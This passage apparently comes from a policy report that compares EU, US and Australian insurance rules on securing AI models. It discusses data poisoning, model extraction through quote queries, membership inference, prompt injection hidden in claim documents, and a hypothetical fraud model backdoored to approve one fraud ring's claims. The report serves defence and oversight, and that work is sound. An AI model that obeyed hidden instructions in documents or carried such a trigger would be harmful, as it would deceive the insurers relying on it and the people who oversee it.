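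EIOPA states its firmest expectation on testing in a passage about systems that are hard to explain. Insurers should thoroughly secure and test uses of AI that could have a high impact on customers or solvency, both before and after release. EIOPA doesn't say which attacks to simulate, what method to use or what result is good enough. An insurer that checked for missing data and one that paid specialists to poison a copy of its model could both claim to have met the expectation.

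EIOPA also expects insurers to explain, at a customer's request, how AI influenced a decision that materially affected the customer. It discusses the trade-off between explainability and accuracy but not the one between explainability and security, although explanations can make a model easier to copy or fool.

An annex to the opinion gives examples of records an insurer could keep for higher-risk uses. One record, "model security", describes how the insurer protects the model from outside attacks and how robust the model is to manipulation. The wording seems to allow a "marketing reference" to the protections instead of a description, so an insurer that buys a model might be able to rely on the supplier's marketing material. A more useful example is that, for high-impact models, the insurer would record the training data, the code and the exact settings, which would help it rebuild a clean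 version after an attack. EIOPA took the examples from a 2021 report by its expert group and included them only as illustrations. In the main text, EIOPA separately expects insurers to keep "appropriate records" of training data and methods, so that models are traceable and reproducible.

### Attacks named in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act contains almost the same sentence about unauthorised third parties, but then gives much more detail. High-risk systems must have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

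- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which the article describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks
- flaws in the model

The article therefore covers leaks as well as tampering. It also treats detection and recovery as separate tasks from prevention, which matters because an insurer may discover poisoning long after it happens. The phrase "where appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the article sets no test method or threshold.

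The duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that builds its own health-pricing model is the provider. If the insurer buys a finished system, the supplier is normally the provider, and the insurer has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system's performance. An insurer that adapts a general-purpose system to price health cover becomes the provider. Providers of health-pricing systems check their own compliance before launch and don't need outside certification.

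The AI Act also places duties on suppliers. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information, technical access and other help it will give. Under the Opinion, insurers should ask for information, but suppliers have no duty to provide it. The Act still has gaps. If someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company must normally share documentation and known failure modes, but it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be converted to high-risk use. The rule on written agreements also exempts free, open-source components other than general-purpose models.

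### High-risk duties from December 2027

Providers originally had to meet these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that price health and life insurance. The legislators postponed them because technical standards and the appointment of national authorities were delayed.

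A system already in service by the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An insurer that launches a health-pricing model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 15. The amendments don't specify whether retraining the same design on new claims counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, an older model could be retrained on poisoned data every year and remain exempt.

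The delay also leaves a temporary gap in guidance. EIOPA excluded high-risk systems from its Opinion to avoid overlap with the AI Act, but the Act's security duties for those systems don't apply until December 2027. Until then, an insurer has more specific EU guidance on protecting a motor-pricing model from poisoning than on protecting a health-pricing model. DORA and insurance law still cover the health model, and supervisors are free to apply EIOPA's reasoning to it.

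The European Parliament and Council also added to the AI Act a provision that already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices. A high-risk system that falls under both laws can meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act through its declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act, provided the declaration covers them. This helps companies that sell pricing software, but probably not an insurer that builds a model only for itself, because the Cyber Resilience Act deals with products on the market.

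### A draft standard for testing

Most of the missing detail should come from a technical standard, prEN 18282, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing to support Article 15. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), dates from May 2026. The German standards institute's notice of the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public enquiry, which is the latest confirmed stage.

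Approval could then be quick, because a temporary measure for AI standards lets CEN and CENELEC skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry is positive (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

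The draft is much more specific than the Opinion or Article 15. Its definition of confidentiality attacks includes model extraction and membership inference, and it describes such attacks as exploiting a system's visible outputs. The standard would therefore cover an attacker who learns from quotations or fraud scores. The draft also distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types instructions into the system, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides them in a document the system later reads. Insurers' document-reading tools mostly face indirect injection.

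The draft has separate clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, testing with manipulated inputs, and testing for leaks. Others cover how much the simulated attacker knows, which events should prompt a new test, and what counts as an acceptable result. The acceptance criteria take up less than a page, so they are unlikely to set a numerical threshold for each attack. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is probably unavoidable because the known defences against hidden triggers are so unreliable, but it means two compliant systems could differ a lot in security.

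CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft for high-risk systems but say it can also apply to other systems. A motor insurer could use it to decide how to test a fraud model, and a supervisor could suggest it as one way to meet EIOPA's expectations.

### A motor model and a health model

Suppose an insurer builds two pricing models from gradient-boosted trees, one for motor cover and one for individual health cover. It launches both in March 2027 and retrains them every year on recent claims.

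| | Motor pricing | Health pricing |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Applies | Applies |
| EIOPA's Opinion | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Article 15 | Doesn't apply | Applies after a significant design change on or after 2 December 2027 |
| Poisoning and manipulated inputs | Named as examples | Named, with measures from prevention to recovery |
| Copying the model through queries | Not mentioned | Covered as a confidentiality attack, on the draft standard's definition |
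| Membership inference | Not mentioned | Covered in the same way |
| Test method | None | Clauses in the draft standard |

DORA sets the same requirements for both models. The insurer must protect both sets of files, back up the data and plan for an outage. If both models run on the same company's cloud, one contract and one exit plan might cover them.

The motor model also falls under the Opinion from its launch. The insurer assesses the model's impact, which is likely to rate fairly high because motor insurance is compulsory and has many customers. The insurer then keeps records of the training data, monitors performance and makes the model resilient to poisoning. But it can meet all of the Opinion's specific expectations without limiting how many quotes one person can request.

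Nothing changes for the health model on 2 December 2027, because the insurer put it into service earlier. If the insurer replaced the model's decision trees with a neural network in 2029, that would very likely be a significant design change, and Article 15 would apply from then on. The insurer would have to consider whether someone could poison the claims data and whether the model's answers reveal whose records it was trained on. If it had launched the original model in January 2028, it would have had to do this from the first day. Insurers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to delay redesigns after it.

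Stricter rules for health pricing make sense, because a leak from a model trained on medical records does more harm than someone copying a motor tariff. But the AI Act's high-risk category doesn't follow security risk closely, because legislators chose the uses in it for their effects on people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A fraud detection model usually falls outside the category, even though fraudsters have more reason to attack it than a health or motor pricing model.

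### Sharing a few AI suppliers

If 50 insurers build their claims assistants on the same language model, an outage of that model stops all 50 assistants. A poisoned update, or a hidden instruction that works well against the model, can also affect all of them. Insurers already depend heavily on outside technology. The first annual report on incidents under DORA found that third parties caused a third of technology failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

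Under DORA, a technology supplier is any outside company that provides services such as cloud computing, software or data analytics, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. A company that runs a fraud model or language model for insurers clearly qualifies. An insurer that downloads a model once and runs it on its own servers may have no such supplier, because DORA's definition covers continuing services.

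#### Registers and exit plans

Each insurer must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and mark those that support critical or important functions. For those functions, it must also record the subcontractors that the service depends on. These records are especially useful for AI because several suppliers may rely on the same model. For example, five insurers might buy claims software from five companies that all send documents to one language model. The main contracts would list five suppliers, and only the subcontractor entries would show the shared one. If the insurers don't consider the software critical, their registers may not show the connection.

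Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, an insurer must consider whether it would depend too much on one supplier or on a supplier that is hard to replace. It must also have a sufficiently tested exit plan that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business. The contract must give the insurer rights to inspect the supplier and a transition period in which to move.

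An insurer that leaves an AI supplier can usually keep its claim documents, but it may be unable to take a model that it fine-tuned on the supplier's servers. A replacement model will respond differently to the same instructions and may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, since resistance varies widely between models. A realistic exit test would therefore run the replacement on old claims, including some with hidden instructions, and compare its results with the original model's. The insurer might also keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims by hand during the change.

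#### Oversight of critical providers

DORA puts technology suppliers that the whole financial sector depends on under direct EU oversight. The European Supervisory Authorities (EIOPA and its counterparts for banking and securities markets) choose these suppliers partly by using registers that financial firms keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists four criteria for the choice: the effect that a large failure would have on the financial system, the importance of the firms that use the supplier, their reliance on it for critical functions, and the difficulty of replacing it.

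The authorities published their list of 19 companies on 18 November 2025.

| Main business | Critical providers |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Data centres and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Digital Realty (Interxion), Equinix, Orange |
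| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes services ranging from processing transactions to hosting customer data. None of the designated providers is a specialist AI developer, but several, including Google and Microsoft, offer AI models through their clouds.

At a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 about how DORA is working, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Seyfferth (2026) reported the same expectation in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*. An AI developer would still have to meet the same four criteria as any other supplier before being designated.

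Oversight involves annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections by joint teams from the EU and national authorities. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the initial staff at about 30 supervisors. The overseers mainly issue recommendations to the provider. They can fine a provider that withholds information, but they depend largely on national supervisors to enforce recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms stop using the service.

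DORA's reach outside the EU is also in doubt. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Under DORA, financial firms can keep using a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months. The same problem would arise with American AI developers, whose training data and engineers may be far from the European office.

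Direct oversight could still help insurers learn how a large developer screens its training data. One insurer has little power to make the developer show this, while an inspection team can ask on behalf of the whole sector. It is unclear whether the teams would examine training data or mainly outages and ordinary security. As PayTechLaw points out, oversight doesn't reduce a financial firm's own responsibility, so an insurer can't treat its supplier's place on the list as evidence that a model is safe.

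### Insurers' objections and EIOPA's answer

Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, supported the Opinion's general aim but objected to much of the draft. It argued in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) that Solvency II, DORA and data-protection law already gave insurers enough ways to manage AI risks. It wanted EIOPA to state which law each expectation was based on. It also feared that supervisors would treat every "should" as an obligation, even though EIOPA had said it was setting no new requirements.

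Insurance Europe called the proportionality test "vague and undefined". The federation asked for expectations to differ between customer-facing and internal uses, between users and developers of AI, and between generative AI and older machine learning. Insurers often can't see the training data or code of systems they buy from suppliers, so the federation said they should only have to take reasonable steps to obtain information.

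EIOPA responded partly by changing the text and partly by restating its position. According to DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025), it published a separate statement on the consultation responses, some of which shared the concern about "should", especially for small firms and low-risk systems. The final Opinion still uses the word throughout. In it, EIOPA also states that the Opinion sets no new requirements and doesn't change the scope of the AI Act or insurance law. EIOPA kept general criteria for proportionality and let insurers adapt all the measures to each use. The criteria include customer-facing use, but EIOPA didn't write separate rules for generative AI.

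The change to the annex is clearer. Insurance Europe had complained that the draft referred to records that "should" be kept. The final version says "could" and calls the examples illustrative. This removed some ambiguity for insurers, but it also weakened the "model security" record, the only item in the Opinion that covers how robust a particular model is to manipulation. EIOPA kept insurers responsible for systems they buy from others, and accepted audits, contract clauses and testing where full information isn't available.

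Each section of the final Opinion begins by citing the relevant laws, which partly meets the request for a clear legal basis. But the cybersecurity section cites Solvency II and DORA together without specifying which expectations come from which law, so an insurer can't tell from it whether DORA itself requires tests against poisoning.

Insurance Europe also argued that insurers should be able to withhold explanations of fraud models from certain audiences, because people could use them to manipulate the models, while still giving auditors what they need. EIOPA didn't directly address this security argument. It seems right, since an insurer can tell a claimant why it refused a claim without revealing the score or the threshold, and can show both to a supervisor.

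Whether insurers face the dual supervision that Insurance Europe warned about depends on which authorities each country chooses. Under the AI Act, financial supervisors are meant to enforce the high-risk rules for insurers, but the federation said that some countries were likely to choose another body, such as the data protection authority. One authority might then inspect an insurer's health-pricing model and another its motor model, even if both ran on the same servers. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems built on general-purpose models, except financial institutions' systems that fall under this national arrangement.

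In August 2027, two years after the opinion's publication, EIOPA plans to evaluate how far national supervisors' practices have converged. The review will come about four months before the high-risk duties start to apply. Supervisors' practices could converge without any of them asking for a poisoning test. EIOPA has also said that it will analyse specific AI systems in more detail and issue further guidance where appropriate, which it could use to recommend test methods or address model theft.

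## United States: state insurance regulators and New York's cybersecurity rule

In the United States, an insurer's cybersecurity duties and its AI duties come from separate documents with different legal force. Each state supervises its own insurance market, and the state supervisors coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws and examination tools but can't impose them. The security documents were a response to breaches of customer data, such as the theft of nearly 79 million people's records from the health insurer Anthem in 2015, while the AI documents came from a concern that AI models would treat customers unfairly. An attack on a fraud-detection model could fall under either set of documents, but neither covers such attacks in much detail.

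### The security track

The NAIC adopted its Insurance Data Security Model Law in 2017. A model law takes effect only where a state legislature passes it, and about half the states have passed a version of this one. New York already had its own rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, which covers banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS). The DFS tightened Part 500 in 2023, and the last of the new duties took effect in November 2025.

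| Duty | NAIC model law | Part 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identify foreseeable threats and review the safeguards every year | At least yearly, and after a change that materially alters cyber risk |
| Access | Limit access to authorized people | Give staff only the access they need, review it yearly and use multi-factor authentication |
| Testing | Regular testing and monitoring | A penetration test at least yearly, from inside and outside the network |
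| Asset inventory | Identify data, devices and systems | A full inventory with each asset's owner, location and sensitivity |
| Suppliers | Check suppliers and require them to protect data | Written policy, checks before signing and contract protections |
| Annual certification | To the home state's commissioner by 15 February | To the DFS by 15 April, signed by the top executive and the head of information security |

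Under Part 500, a firm that has not materially complied must file an acknowledgement that lists the sections it failed to meet, instead of a certificate. This requirement makes the executives personally answerable for what they sign.

These duties protect "nonpublic information", which under Part 500 includes customers' records and any business information that would materially harm the firm if tampered with. An insurer could reasonably treat a fraud model's training data as protected, and its risk assessment could then cover data poisoning. But the DFS doesn't prescribe that reading, and the annual penetration test doesn't require it either. A tester who fails to break into the network can report no problems without checking how the model handles false claims.

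The reporting duty has a similar limit. Insurers must tell the DFS within 72 hours about an incident that is reasonably likely to cause material harm to a material part of their normal operations, among other triggers. As in Hong Kong, the harm from a fraud model that misses one repair shop's false invoices might never reach that threshold.

### The AI bulletin

A state's insurance commissioner can issue the NAIC's model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023, without a vote in the legislature. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*). Commissioners use it to explain how existing laws on unfair trade practices, claims handling and corporate governance apply to AI. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot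 in 2026*). The NAIC does not appear to have revised the bulletin since 2023, and a draft examination tool from August 2026 still takes its definitions from that text where available.

The bulletin calls for a written programme covering governance, risk management, internal controls, and third-party AI systems and data. Two of its expectations are useful for security. Insurers should have procedures for data lineage and integrity, which track where data came from and whether it is still correct, and these would help after a poisoning attack. Insurers should also protect nonpublic information, including against unauthorized access to the predictive models. This fairly clearly covers the theft of model files, but it applies poorly to extraction by queries, because anyone is allowed to ask for a quote.

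Some states are going further. In December 2026, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, along with a requirement that insurers be able to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). A halt mechanism would limit the damage if hidden text in a document hijacked an AI claims agent. It would help less with a poisoned fraud-detection model, because all of that model's actions are authorized.

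California's solvency requirements will make insurers assess how AI, cyber threats and other risks could affect their finances, as Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports. The state also began collecting information on insurers' AI use in November, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

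### The evaluation tool

The NAIC has been writing a set of questionnaires for state examiners to check whether insurers follow the bulletin. The set was first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, but by August 2026 the NAIC had renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (*Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). The new name reflects how examiners use it, alongside their existing handbooks for financial and market conduct examinations.

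Version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) included in its meeting papers for 31 August, has four exhibits. Examiners can use any of them, change the questions, or stop after the first.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|
| A | Counts of AI systems and models in 13 areas of the business, such as claims and fraud, plus an inventory of models with their inherent risk |
| B | Its AI governance programme, as a narrative or a checklist |
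| C | Fifteen details about each high-risk model, including version, developer, limitations and testing |
| D | The source of each type of data used to train, test or run its models, from aerial images to loss experience |

Exhibit A avoids two weaknesses in other frameworks. It records every AI system in use, whereas Hong Kong's framework stops counting machine learning as a new technology after a year. Exhibit A's model counts also include generalized linear models, which EIOPA's Opinion may not cover.

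But the counts cover only models with a direct effect on consumers or a material effect on finances. A fraud model that influences whether the insurer pays a claim should qualify. A tool that extracts figures from medical reports might not, because under the draft the consumer test applies less to systems such as back-office tools. Exhibit C narrows the scope further, because the insurer sets its own criteria for high risk.

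An examiner can learn a good deal about an insurer's suppliers from Exhibits B, C and D. In Exhibit B, the insurer explains how it tests and monitors vendors' systems. Exhibit C covers who developed the model, the vendor's name, and whether the insurer can modify the model. Exhibit D names the vendor of each type of purchased data and lists the models that rely on it. If a seller of driving records discovered that someone had corrupted its files, an examiner could use these answers to quickly identify the models that might be affected.

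Exhibit D works less well for an insurer's own data. It has one column for internal sources and another for third parties. Past claims would normally go in the internal column, although policyholders, garages and clinics wrote much of their content. An insurer could therefore describe its fraud model's training data as entirely internal even though outsiders had supplied most of the records.

### Questions about poisoning, theft and manipulation

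No question in version 5.0 names data poisoning, model theft or manipulated inputs. It has none on prompt injection or membership inference either. Four items come closest:

- Checklist item 3d in Exhibit B concerns the privacy and protection of consumer data used in AI systems. An insurer could answer by describing encryption, without considering what a model's answers reveal.
- Item 3h concerns AI risks in the software development lifecycle. This could include checks on training data, if the insurer's development rules contain any.
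- Field 9 in Exhibit C covers a model's limitations and the guardrails around it, such as limits on data unlike what it was trained on. A manipulated claim usually looks like ordinary data.
- Field 11 covers the testing of outputs, with drift, accuracy, unfair discrimination and falling performance as examples. A hidden trigger can leave all of these almost unchanged.

Suppose a motor insurer's fraud model contains a trigger that makes it approve claims from one fraud ring. The insurer fills in Exhibit C truthfully, reporting version 3 of a tree-based model, built in-house, tested last month and 95% accurate, with no sign of drift. An examiner would have no reason to doubt these answers, and the insurer would keep paying the ring's claims.

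A skilled examiner could still learn more, because states may add questions. Version 5.0 also has a more open-ended prompt in Exhibit B, which covers how the insurer developed and tested its material AI systems and where they depart from its established IT and data-handling practices. An examiner could follow up by asking who can add records to the training data and whether the insurer keeps an older version of the model. Adding a field for tests against deliberate attacks would make the review depend less on the examiner's skill.

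### What the pilot found

Twelve states joined the pilot, which began in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. New York, which has the most detailed security rule, did not join. Some states used the exhibits in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. As of 1 June, some had not yet sent inquiries because they were waiting for an examination to start, according to minutes in the NAIC's meeting materials (2026).

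The findings published by the end of August are more about the questionnaire than the insurers. Companies and states had trouble with its terms, including "materiality" and the difference between an AI programme and a governance programme. According to the staff's summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, they responded by tying materiality to the definition in the financial examiners' handbook, separating AI systems from AI models, and explicitly requesting a model inventory, which had only been implied before. They also added questions on explainability and on the oversight of vendors' models. None of the listed changes concerns attacks on models.

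At the working group's meeting on 13 August, AM Best's Imsirovic suggested that supervisors look for examples in which a reviewer had overruled a system, and for proof that the insurer could return to a safe version after a vendor's update. He said a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to action. He also argued that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment, since better tools or wider permissions can raise the risk while the model stays the same. Exhibit C has fields for a model's version number and testing date but not for its permissions, although Exhibit B has a general question on autonomy and reversibility.

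The NAIC planned to publish version 6.0 for comment in October and consider version 7.0 for adoption at its autumn national meeting in November. Whether members adopted it is unconfirmed, and version 5.0 is the latest version whose contents are confirmed. If adopted, the supplement would be available to every state, but no state would have to use it.

### Insurers' objections

In a joint letter on the *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2025), eight trade associations representing life, health, property and reinsurance companies, among others, objected to how the NAIC was developing the pilot. Two days later, the working group spent half a day editing the draft on screen with industry present. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that supervisors were going ahead but expected more drafts.

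Insurers' most specific complaints were about the workload. In the NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, one group recommended dropping Exhibit D. It called the exhibit "overly burdensome", said some of the data types were unclear or very broad, and suggested leaving them to the NAIC's privacy working group.

The supervisors kept Exhibit D but reduced the work for insurers in other ways. Version 5.0 lets an insurer propose an existing inventory in place of Exhibit A and refer to answers it has already given another state. Examiners should narrow their requests in a limited examination. Staff also removed a column from Exhibit D that had required insurers to list the relevant models separately for each type of data.

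Keeping Exhibit D was the right decision for security because it is the only exhibit that systematically traces data to its source. The complaint about breadth still has some merit, because an examiner learns more about poisoning from a short account of who can write to the few most important sources than from a long list of data types, such as weather and voice analysis.

Confidentiality was another concern. The supervisors responded that each state will keep responses confidential under its own laws, and that examiners should cite the statutes that protect them. This addresses public disclosure but not theft. A fraud ring that stole a completed set of exhibits would learn which model screens claims, what its limitations are and when the insurer last tested it. State insurance departments therefore need to protect these files as carefully as insurers do.

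The exhibits are optional for supervisors, but not necessarily for insurers that receive them. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises companies to treat a pilot request as an early examination, because their answers may influence what examiners look at later. In version 5.0, supervisors likewise state that responses should affect how they plan an examination. The supplement creates no new requirements for AI programmes, but insurers may well start keeping whatever records it lists, so leaving out attacks on models could have a real effect.

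### New York's letters on AI and cybersecurity

On 16 October 2024, the DFS sent the firms it regulates a letter about AI and cybersecurity. The letter imposed no duties beyond Part 500 and explained how firms should use the existing rule to address AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Updates Financial Services Cybersecurity Regulation to Address AI Risks* (2024). The DFS described four main risks, two from attackers who use AI and two from a firm's own use of AI.

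| Risk in the letter | Type | Part 500 duties said to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception with AI, such as a faked voice or video | Attack made with AI | Multi-factor authentication, staff training |
| Faster and larger attacks on ordinary systems | Attack made with AI | Risk assessment, monitoring, incident plans |
| Theft of the large amounts of personal data that AI needs | Insurer's own AI | Access limits, data disposal, inventories |
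| Weaknesses at AI suppliers and other vendors | Insurer's own AI | Supplier checks and contract terms |

In the last two rows, the DFS mostly treats an AI system as a store of data that attackers might steal or a link to a supplier they might break into. None of the four headings covers poisoning or a claim written to fool a model. An insurer could still include these attacks in its risk assessment, because the DFS expects that assessment to cover the firm's own use of AI and any weaknesses in its AI applications.

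The letter goes further by suggesting that firms using AI products consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract nonpublic information. This applies to membership inference, and it could also reveal someone coaxing a claims assistant into disclosing another customer's file. It doesn't clearly cover copying a tariff, since prices shown to the public are hard to call nonpublic.

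Later guidance has mostly concerned suppliers and outside attackers. In October 2025, the DFS suggested that contracts with suppliers specify whether they may train AI models on a firm's data. The two letters of May 2026 dealt with frontier models that find software flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS issues dual guidance on heightened cybersecurity threats frontier AI risks* lists recommended steps, including faster patching, mapping a firm's dependencies on suppliers, and testing and human oversight of AI-written code before release. A dependency map could show that several claims tools rely on the same language model, but not whether crafted inputs can easily make that model produce wrong outputs.

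The legal weight of these letters is slightly unclear. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) explains that the measures in the broader May letter are best practices and may exceed Part 500's explicit minimum. Greenberg Traurig notes that the DFS didn't specify which ones do. Yet Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the DFS has cited earlier letters in consent orders, the settlements that end its enforcement cases. An insurer that ignored the suggestion about unusual queries and then lost data through such queries would have a weak argument that it hadn't been warned.

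### Driving-licence numbers from quote tools

New York has already penalized insurers for exposing information through their query interfaces. The cases involved ordinary web software and databases, not attacks on machine-learning models.

To shorten their online quote forms, car insurers asked visitors for a name, address and date of birth, then used these to fetch further details from a data provider, often including a driving-licence number. Some sites hid part of the number on the screen but sent all of it to the visitor's browser, where anyone who opened the page's code could read it. The insurer Root exposed full numbers in a document generated at the end of the quote process.

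Attackers already had names and birth dates from other breaches. They automated filling in the forms to collect a licence number for each person, then used some of the numbers to file fraudulent unemployment claims during the pandemic. The method needed little computing power. A program making one successful request every ten seconds would take less than two weeks to collect 116,000 numbers, about as many as attackers took from GEICO for New Yorkers.

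The campaign also reached insurance agents' tools. At Travelers, attackers used stolen passwords to log in to a portal for agents that had no multi-factor authentication. The company didn't notice the intrusion for more than seven months.

| Insurer | Settlement | New Yorkers affected | Penalty | Penalty per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEICO | November 2024 | About 116,000 | $9.75 million | $84 |
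| Travelers | November 2024 | About 4,000 | $1.55 million | $388 |
| Root | March 2025 | About 45,000 | $975,000 | $22 |
| Eight others, including Farmers and Liberty Mutual | October 2025 | Over 825,000 | $14.2 million | About $17 |

The amounts per person vary so much that the number of victims can't have been the main factor in setting the penalties.

The DFS and the state's attorney general jointly brought the 2024 cases. The DFS acted under Part 500, while the attorney general relied on section 899-bb of the General Business Law, which requires businesses holding New Yorkers' private information to use reasonable safeguards. That section was also the basis for the Root settlement. Several Part 500 duties directly address these failures. A thorough risk assessment would have covered the data that a public form sends out, multi-factor authentication would have made the agents' stolen passwords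 much less useful, and better monitoring could have revealed the automated requests.

#### What the breaches mean for models

Anyone running an interface that answers queries should check the whole response, including anything the browser doesn't display. A claims portal might show a customer only that a claim needs further review, while the response also contains a fraud score of 0.83. An attacker who found the score could use it to adjust a false claim or to copy the model with far fewer queries.

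Access controls also offer little protection when anyone can request a quote, and this attack was visible only across many requests. In February 2021 the DFS warned insurers about the campaign and told them to look for unusual numbers of abandoned quotes. Someone copying a tariff would also leave many abandoned quotes. Fixing the public website is not enough if an agents' portal or a connection to a comparison site returns the same information.

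However, the remedy for the licence numbers doesn't work for models. An insurer can end that leak by no longer sending licence numbers to the browser, and still give a quote. It can't withhold the price, so a quote tool that fully satisfied the DFS after these cases could still reveal the insurer's tariff. The penalties concerned personal data, so they aren't evidence that New York would punish an insurer for revealing its tariff this way.

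Counting abandoned quotes may also become less useful as a warning sign. Consumers are starting to use AI agents to compare prices, and an agent can request dozens of quotes without buying anything. The DFS noted the use of agents for price comparison in a request for information on consumer-facing AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The request was issued around the start of December 2026. One of its four groups of questions covers the cybersecurity risks that agents pose, and the DFS says the answers will inform future policy.

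## Australia and Bermuda: AI added to existing security standards

Supervisors in Australia and Bermuda have taken much the same approach as New York, whose letters explain how an existing cybersecurity rule applies to AI. Neither supervisor has written separate security rules for models. Australia relies on a binding standard that does not mention AI. Bermuda has drafted guidance that names many attacks on models but creates no new duties.

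### Australia's security standard

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises insurers, banks and superannuation (pension) funds, and its *Prudential Standard CPS 234 Information Security* (2019) binds all of them. The standard has only 36 numbered paragraphs, compared with Hong Kong's 221 control principles, because it mostly sets aims and lets firms choose the controls. An insurer's security must be "commensurate with the size and extent of threats" to its information assets, and its board is ultimately responsible for that security.

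The standard defines an information asset as any information or information technology, including software and data. This clearly covers a fraud model, its training data, and even a simple pricing formula, whether or not it counts as AI. The standard also defines integrity broadly, as completeness and accuracy as well as freedom from unauthorized change. A policyholder who plants a false claim in the training data through the normal claims form has arguably made no unauthorized change, but the data is now less accurate. An insurer could therefore treat data poisoning as a security incident. Copying a tariff by requesting quotes is harder to fit within these definitions, as it is under the NAIC's bulletin.

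Insurers must test their controls through a systematic programme. The type and frequency of tests depend on how quickly threats change, how sensitive and critical the asset is, the consequences of an incident, how often the asset changes, and how exposed it is to environments where the insurer can't enforce its own policies. A fraud model retrained monthly on claims written by outsiders would rate high on nearly all of these, so the standard appears to call for frequent tests of such a model, including after retraining. The testers must be independent and "appropriately skilled", which for a fraud model ought to mean they understand machine learning. But APRA doesn't specify which attacks to simulate, so an insurer could test only the server the model runs on and believe it had complied.

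An insurer must notify APRA within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident that materially affected it or its policyholders, or could have done so. The effect can be purely financial, so a poisoned fraud model is more likely to be reportable in Australia, as under DORA, than in Hong Kong.

An insurer must also tell APRA within 10 business days if it finds a material weakness in its controls that it doesn't expect to fix promptly, even if nobody has exploited the weakness yet. If an insurer tested its fraud model, found it easy to fool and knew of no reliable fix, it might have to report that. If it never ran the test, it would have nothing to report, although it might be breaching the duty to test.

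#### Operational risk

APRA's standard on operational risk, CPS 230, took effect in July 2025. An insurer must identify its critical operations, which normally include claims processing. For each one, it must set a minimum service level and limits on how long the operation can be disrupted and how much data can be lost. It must also manage the suppliers those operations depend on. These rules are well suited to a supplier outage that stops a claims assistant, but they are less useful against poisoning, for the same reason that the IAIS's impact tolerances are.

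#### Independent assessments

APRA required more than 300 firms to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance with CPS 234. Its first published findings, in July 2023, covered about a quarter of regulated firms. Many had not fully identified and classified their critical and sensitive information assets. Others had weak testing programmes, knew too little about their suppliers' security, or did not regularly test their incident plans.

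These findings predate most insurers' use of generative AI, but the first weakness matters a great deal for models because an insurer that hasn't listed its training data as a sensitive asset has no reason to test who can add to it.

### The Medibank breach

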